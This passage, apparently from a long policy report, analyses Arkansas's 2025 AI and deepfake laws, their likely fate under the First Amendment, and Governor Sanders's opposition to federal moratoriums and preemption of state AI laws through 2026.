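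If a man sells diet pills using a deepfake video of a woman praising them, Act 827 does not apply because the video is not sexual. She can sue him under the publicity-rights statute, but none of the four acts makes what he did a crime.

If a man makes a deepfake of a candidate accepting an envelope of cash and posts it nine days before the election, none of the four acts gives her a remedy, because the video is neither sexual nor an advertisement for a product. She could sue for defamation. As a candidate, she would have to prove that he knew the video was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, which should be easy because he made it. But she would be unlikely to win a judgment before the vote.

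### House Bills 1041 and 1141

Two bills would have covered the third video. Representative Andrew Collins, a Democrat, filed *House Bill 1041* in November 2024. As filed, it would have barred anyone from distributing a deceptive deepfake of a candidate or party within 90 days of an election without a disclosure, such as "This content has been manipulated or artificially generated." A visual label had to be at least as large as the largest other text on the screen and, in a video, stay there throughout. Candidates could ask a court to stop publication. The State Board of Election Commissioners could fine violators up to $1,000 in ordinary cases, $5,000 if they intended to cause violence, and $10,000 for repeat offenses. Satire and parody were exempt, as were news outlets that warned their audience about the material.

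Representative Richardson and Senator Bryant, the Republican sponsors of Acts 159 and 927, proposed criminal penalties instead. The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1141* (2025), as filed, would have added four misdemeanors to the state's election law. Two covered campaign messages falsely presented as coming from someone else. A third covered altered images, with a defense for labeled images and an exception for satire. The fourth, which had neither that defense nor that exception, covered publishing a "deep fake video" in the last 90 days of a campaign in order to injure a candidate or influence the result.

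Both bills died in House committees when the legislature adjourned on May 5, 2025. The House had amended House Bill 1041 three times, on January 16, February 27 and March 19, and House Bill 1141 once, on February 12, according to Open States' *HB 1041* and *HB 1141*. Neither bill received a recorded vote, and the legislative record includes no reason for their failure. Campaigns & Elections' *Here Are the States Making Big Moves Toward AI Regulation in 2025* (2025) called the two bills a bipartisan effort, so party conflict is not an obvious explanation. PRIA's bill tracker page *AR HB1041 2025* lists Richardson and Bryant, both Republicans, as House Bill 1041's main sponsors, with Collins and another Democrat as cosponsors. The two Republicans may have dropped their bill in favor of Collins's.

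Arkansas has no election deepfake statute, according to Recording Law's legal guide *Arkansas Deepfake Laws* (2026). Twenty other states had such laws by the spring of 2025, according to R Street's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), and 31 did by June 2026, according to a count reported in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Twenty-eight of the 31 require labels, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban some election deepfakes even with a label.

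Legislators could begin filing bills for the 2027 session on November 16, 2026, according to Texarkana Today's *Dalby-led panel weighs home detention for older inmates, automatic record sealing* (2026). Early coverage, such as Moore's *Arkansas lawmakers file early bills on Medicaid, energy law repeal* (2026), has focused on other subjects, and there is no sign so far of a new deepfake bill.

### Would the election bills have survived in court?

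Laws on election deepfakes restrict political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. A court will usually uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, a test called strict scrutiny. False speech has some protection too. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false statements about ballot questions. The court reasoned that opponents could answer a false claim with their own speech.

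House Bill 1041 in particular might have faced the same legal trouble as a 2024 California law against deceptive election content. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, challenged the California law after posting a fake campaign advertisement in Kamala Harris's voice. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. One problem was that the law required a label on parodies as large as the largest other text, which could fill the screen and obscure the message. House Bill 1041 had the same size rule, but it exempted parodies, which would have avoided the worst of the problem.

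Kohls also challenged Minnesota's election deepfake law, together with a state legislator. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, and the Eighth Circuit upheld that decision. The courts ruled this way because Kohls's labeled parodies did not fall under the law and the legislator had waited too long to sue, so the rulings give little indication of whether the law is constitutional.

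House Bill 1141's rule on videos would have been the hardest part of either bill to defend. It defined a deepfake video as one that appears to show a real person doing something that never happened. It did not require that anyone be deceived, so a comedy sketch meant to hurt a candidate could have been a crime. A narrower law, limited to realistic fakes that a person knows to be false and intends voters to believe, would be easier to defend, but Arkansas would still have to explain why rebuttals and defamation suits are not enough.

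### The First Amendment and the laws that passed

Act 977 faces an older obstacle in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that appear to show a minor in sexual conduct. States can ban real child abuse images, even ones that are not legally obscene, because producing them harms a child. The Court held that this reason does not apply to images made without a child. The government argued that realistic fakes would make it harder to convict people who had real images, but the Court ruled that the government cannot ban protected speech to suppress unprotected speech.

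Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law, and Arkansas's definition of "indistinguishable" follows it almost word for word. However, the federal law generally lets defendants avoid conviction for possessing or distributing such an image if they prove that nobody used a real child to make it. This defense is not available if the image was altered to show an identifiable child. Act 977 has no equivalent defense and does not require the image to be obscene, so it is broader than the federal law on the point that decided *Ashcroft*.

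How well the Act withstands court challenges will depend on the image. Arkansas has a strong case when the image shows a real child's face. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had put a girl's face on a sexual picture of adults, because the picture could harm her even though nobody had abused her to make it. The state can also punish people who distribute obscene images, whether or not the child is real.

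Arkansas's law is most open to challenge when it is applied to someone who possesses a wholly synthetic image at home. In February 2025, in *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children. The judge relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the private possession of obscene material, but allowed charges of producing and distributing such images to go ahead. The government appealed. The ruling doesn't bind Arkansas courts, but a defendant there could make the same argument.

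Arkansas could reply that the facts have changed since 2002. Investigators now struggle to tell synthetic images from photographs, and Stanford researchers found in 2023 that a widely used image training set contained links to real abuse material. In *Ashcroft*, Justice Clarence Thomas left open whether better technology might justify a ban. These are serious arguments, but a trial court cannot overrule the Supreme Court. Unless the justices revisit *Ashcroft*, Arkansas will probably have trouble convicting someone for merely possessing a synthetic image that is not obscene and shows no real child.

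Act 827 is easier to defend, at least when applied to people who spread fakes. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, largely because those laws protect privacy. A fake reveals no private fact, so Arkansas would have to rely more on the damage to the victim's reputation and dignity. That argument is strong when a convincing fake is circulating, but considerably weaker when its creator hasn't shared it.

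### The federal Take It Down Act and enforcement in Arkansas

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025, making it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images online without consent, including realistic digital forgeries. Publishing them carries up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. The federal offense is narrower than Act 827 in some respects. It does not punish someone only for creating a fake, and if the fake depicts an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image is not a matter of public concern.

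The federal law's removal requirement is more useful to most victims. Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove known copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. Arkansas law has no similar requirement, and a civil claim under Act 827 could take months or years to produce an order. The federal law doesn't let victims sue for damages, so the Jonesboro candidate would need it to get the pornographic video taken offline and state law to seek compensation.

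No prosecution or civil suit under Act 827 appears to have made the news by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that none exists, since a first offense is a misdemeanor and local courts handle most misdemeanors without press coverage. In October 2026, however, the Fayetteville radio station KUAF broadcast an interview with Leah Juliett, a survivor and campaigner, about the Act and a local gathering on AI-generated abuse (Kellams 2026, *Leah Juliett on fighting AI-generated sexual abuse in Arkansas*).

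Prosecutors regularly use the statute that Act 977 amended, but it is hard to tell whether they rely on its new wording. In October 2026, Miller County prosecutors charged an 18-year-old with 18 counts under the statute, 17 of them dated after the Act took effect. As Walsh notes, the prosecutors filed no affidavit, so the court file does not describe what investigators found, and nothing in the file points to AI.

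## Sanders and the fight over a federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

A month after Sanders signed the last of Arkansas's 2025 AI laws, the US House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years. Sanders, who was President Trump's press secretary in his first term, campaigned against the provision but supported the rest of the bill.

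### The moratorium in the House bill

The moratorium was a short section of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025. *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), published by the Transparency Coalition, which opposed the provision, reproduces the text. The section barred states, counties and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, though states could still pass such laws. It defined an automated decision system as any process that uses AI, statistics or data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation that materially influences a human decision, so the ban covered much more than chatbots and image generators.

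The House version of the ban exempted laws that mainly remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up permits and purchasing. Supporters said it also exempted general laws, such as those against fraud. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said states would be free to enforce consumer protection laws that did not single out AI. The wording only partly supports his claim, because the drafters joined the conditions for an exemption with "and." Read literally, the ban exempted a general law only if the law's main purpose was also to promote AI.

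A separate exception covered any provision whose violation "carries a criminal penalty." A House Energy and Commerce Committee spokesperson linked this change to enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material, according to *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a report from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

### How the Senate changed it

Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule bars such a bill from including provisions that have no real effect on the budget, and a plain ban on state laws was unlikely to meet that test. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal money. His June 5 version, which the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) prints in full,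 would have denied broadband funds to states that enforced AI laws. It kept the ten-year term but had no exception for criminal laws.

The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which had $42.45 billion to extend internet service. Cruz's bill added $500 million, an average of $10 million per state, and he maintained that only states that chose to take the new money would have to pause their AI laws. But Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, read a later June draft to mean that a state that took any of the new money and then broke the condition could lose its entire broadband grant. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that even states that refused the new money would have to comply.

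The Senate revised the text again on June 27. The changes addressed nearly all of the funding problems that the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had identified in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), though the center still saw some ambiguity. If Cruz was right about the money, Arkansas could have turned down its share and kept enforcing all of its AI laws.

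On June 29, Cruz reached a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. It shortened the moratorium to five years and let states keep enforcing certain kinds of general law, including laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A second commentary titled *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) concluded that this condition would probably defeat the exemptions. Tennessee's law against cloning singers' voices, which Blackburn wanted to protect, applies almost entirely to AI companies, so its burden on AI is arguably disproportionate by design.

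### The case for a ban and Sanders's reply

Supporters argued that 50 sets of state rules would be costly to follow, especially for small companies. A US Chamber of Commerce official told a House hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws" and would keep the United States ahead of its adversaries. Some opponents accepted part of this case. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) agreed that national rules could spare startups high compliance costs and help American firms compete abroad.

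However, the moratorium would have removed state requirements without setting national rules to replace them. Cruz's version might not have ended the patchwork, because states could decline the money. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) predicted in a letter to senators that many would. Lutnick's promise of one standard contradicted Cruz's assurance that participation was voluntary.

In *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI*, published in The Washington Post on June 26, Sanders praised Trump's bill and blamed Congress for adding the provision. The next day, Sanders and 16 other Republican governors (2025) made much the same case to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson, in several places word for word.

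The other signatories were the governors of Alabama, Alaska, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming. The ten Republican governors who did not sign were those of Texas and Florida, the two largest Republican-led states, and of Indiana, Mississippi, Nevada, New Hampshire, Ohio, Vermont, Virginia and West Virginia. They did not necessarily support the moratorium. In Texas, Attorney General Ken Paxton urged both of the state's senators to oppose it, the Dallas Express reported.

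Sanders made three main arguments: the moratorium would suspend laws that states had already passed to protect people, above all children; the founders had meant states to experiment with different policies; and Congress was too slow to be trusted to protect people, as its failure to protect children on social media had shown. She agreed that the United States had to win the AI competition with China but denied that this justified leaving Americans unprotected. She cited Arkansas's restrictions on Chinese-owned land as proof that states took the threat seriously, but those restrictions are little evidence of whether differing AI rules slow American companies down.

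Her argument about Congress was the strongest, although Congress had already legislated on sexual deepfakes, the harm she stressed most. Trump had signed that law, the Take It Down Act, five weeks earlier. Congress had passed nothing comparable on most other uses of AI.

### Could Arkansas still have banned AI-generated child abuse images?

Sanders wrote that the bill would leave Arkansas and other states "unable to ban AI child pornography" for ten years. Whether the bill would block such a ban, or Arkansas's other AI laws, depends on the version.

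| Arkansas law | House text, May 22 | Senate text, June 5 | Compromise, June 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 977, realistic images of child sexual abuse | Enforceable, because it carries criminal penalties | At risk | Exempt if it passes the burden test |
| Act 827, crime of making or sharing sexual deepfakes | Enforceable, for the same reason | At risk | Probably exempt if it passes the burden test |
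| Act 827, civil claims | At risk | At risk | Probably exempt if they pass the burden test |
| Act 159, AI copies used commercially | At risk | At risk | Exempt if it passes the burden test |
| Act 848, AI policies for public bodies | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Act 927, ownership of content and models | Probably unaffected | Probably unaffected | Probably unaffected |

Her claim was wrong about the House bill, which let states enforce criminal laws. It was more plausible about the Senate's June 5 text, which had no such exception. Opponents did not always distinguish between the two bills. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* discussed them together and said that criminal deepfake laws would survive.

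Even the Senate text only put Act 977 at legal risk, so Sanders's word "unable" was too strong. Arkansas could have declined the new money, unless Cantwell was right about the existing grants. If it accepted the money, prosecutors could have argued that a ban on possessing or distributing an image regulates people rather than AI systems. Haykel thought courts might read the moratorium broadly enough to cover laws on what AI produces, so this argument might have failed. Even then, Arkansas's older law covered computer-generated images that depicted a real child, and federal prosecutors could have brought their own cases.

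The compromise would have reduced the risk but not removed it. A judge would be very unlikely to call a ban on child abuse images an "undue" burden on AI, but could still find it "disproportionate", which is a separate test, because Act 977's new wording is aimed at images made with AI. Bullock and Arnold thought private parties could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing a law covered by the moratorium, so Arkansas could have faced challenges from defendants and companies as well as the federal government.

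The dispute over Act 848 is about interstate commerce. Haykel thought the moratorium was unlikely to void similar laws in California and New Hampshire, because they govern a state's own agencies. Cantwell expected it to block state rules on buying and using commercially available AI, the kind most Arkansas counties would use. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, Cantwell also warned that the moratorium threatened a 1981 Arkansas law against automated telemarketing calls. That seems doubtful, since a machine that dials numbers and plays a recording does not produce a score or recommendation for anyone to act on.

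In both the article and the letter, Sanders described Act 927 as "basic copyright guidelines." This is inexact, because the Act deals with ownership and does not grant copyright, which only federal law can do. The Arkansas Governor's Office press release about the letter, *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress to Remove AI Regulatory*, used the slightly better phrase "basic AI intellectual property protections." Act 927 was also a weak example of what the moratorium threatened, since a rule about ownership places few limits on AI companies.

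### The 99–1 vote

Blackburn abandoned the compromise less than 24 hours after agreeing to it. Axios (2025) quoted her warning that the new text could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the moratorium, and early on July 1 the Senate agreed, 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

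The margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition, since Cruz voted to delete the provision once his deal had collapsed. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* quotes him as saying that it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with the deal. Her vote appears to have mattered a great deal. Republicans held 53 seats, and four of their senators, including Blackburn, had openly opposed the moratorium from the start, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. If the other three had joined all 47 Democrats and independents, the amendment to delete the moratorium would have failed on a 50–50 tie with Blackburn on Cruz's side and passed 51–49 with her against him.

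Many groups besides the governors opposed the ban. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* notes that forty attorneys general and at least 260 state legislators from both parties had objected. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) also lists labor unions, religious organizations and more than 100 consumer and children's groups among the opponents. Conservative activists such as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, attacked the ban as a gift to technology companies, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed it too.

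By praising the rest of the bill in their letter, the governors made it easier for Republican senators to reject the moratorium without seeming to oppose Trump. The 17 signatories' states had elected 32 of the 53 Republican senators, including Thune of South Dakota. Trump had not taken a clear public position, as Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) points out, although Cruz said that the president had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement." No senator seems to have credited the letter with changing a vote, and Blackburn had opposed the moratorium for weeks before it. The letter probably helped to isolate Cruz but did not decide the outcome.

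Sanders called the vote "a monumental win" and thanked Blackburn for leading it. The Arkansas Governor's Office headlined the statement *Following Calls from Sanders, AI Regulatory Moratorium Removed from One, Big, Beautiful*, which gave Sanders a larger role than her own words did.

### The defense bill and Trump's executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Sanders again called on them to drop it. Opposing the ban was harder this time because Trump had publicly demanded a single federal standard, so she could no longer present it as something Congress had slipped into his bill. In early December, the leaders left the ban out of the defense bill.

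Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after a state pays for broadband construction. The order did not cancel any state law, and Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no power to do so. To block one, the task force has to persuade a court that the law is unconstitutional, conflicts with federal law or is otherwise unlawful.

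The order asked White House advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules, but told them not to target otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centers or a state government's own purchase and use of AI. Act 977 falls under child safety and Act 848 under government use. Act 159, Act 927 and the parts of Act 827 that protect adults fit none of these exceptions. But the exceptions limit only the proposed legislation, so the task force could in principle sue over any of the five acts.

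The order's threat to Arkansas seems small. It directed the Commerce Department to identify onerous state laws, including at least those that force AI models to alter truthful output or that compel unconstitutional disclosures, and none of Arkansas's 2025 laws does either. Act 927 is the easiest to attack in court, because the government could argue that federal copyright law preempts it, but it places little burden on AI companies. They have more reason to dislike Act 827, which allows civil claims against developers. But in challenging those claims, the administration would be siding with developers of deepfake tools months after Trump signed the Take It Down Act.

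There is no sign that the task force has sued Arkansas or that the state has lost broadband money over its AI laws. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI instead challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the state replaced with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Other states kept legislating, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

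It is less clear how far Sanders has pursued the fight in 2026. Arkansas issued its main AI policy for state agencies ten weeks after the order, but that policy covers the state government's own use of AI, which Trump had told his advisers to leave to the states.

### Preemption bills in 2026

The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had criticized the 2025 moratorium, released a draft that would override state laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). It was narrower than the moratorium because it covered only laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Most of Arkansas's AI laws concern how people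 use AI or what they make with it. The most likely exceptions were Act 827's claims against developers and Act 927's rule on trained models.

Days later, the White House was offering to accept federal laws on children's online safety, digital copies of people and age checks if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). This was close to what Blackburn had demanded in 2025, when she refused to restrict the states until Congress had passed its own protections. The trade would also have answered part of Sanders's complaint about waiting for "as-yet-unwritten regulations." In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would let the government block unsafe models and have federal law override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

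On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement that did not need Congress's approval. Under the statement, federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for users, protections for minors or state purchasing. On November 19, Trahan proposed replacing the limit on states with a federal minimum standard, which would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats will hold the House majority from January 2027, which improves the chances of that approach. Arkansas's 2025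 laws do not require developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, so neither version of the bill would displace much of what Sanders signed.
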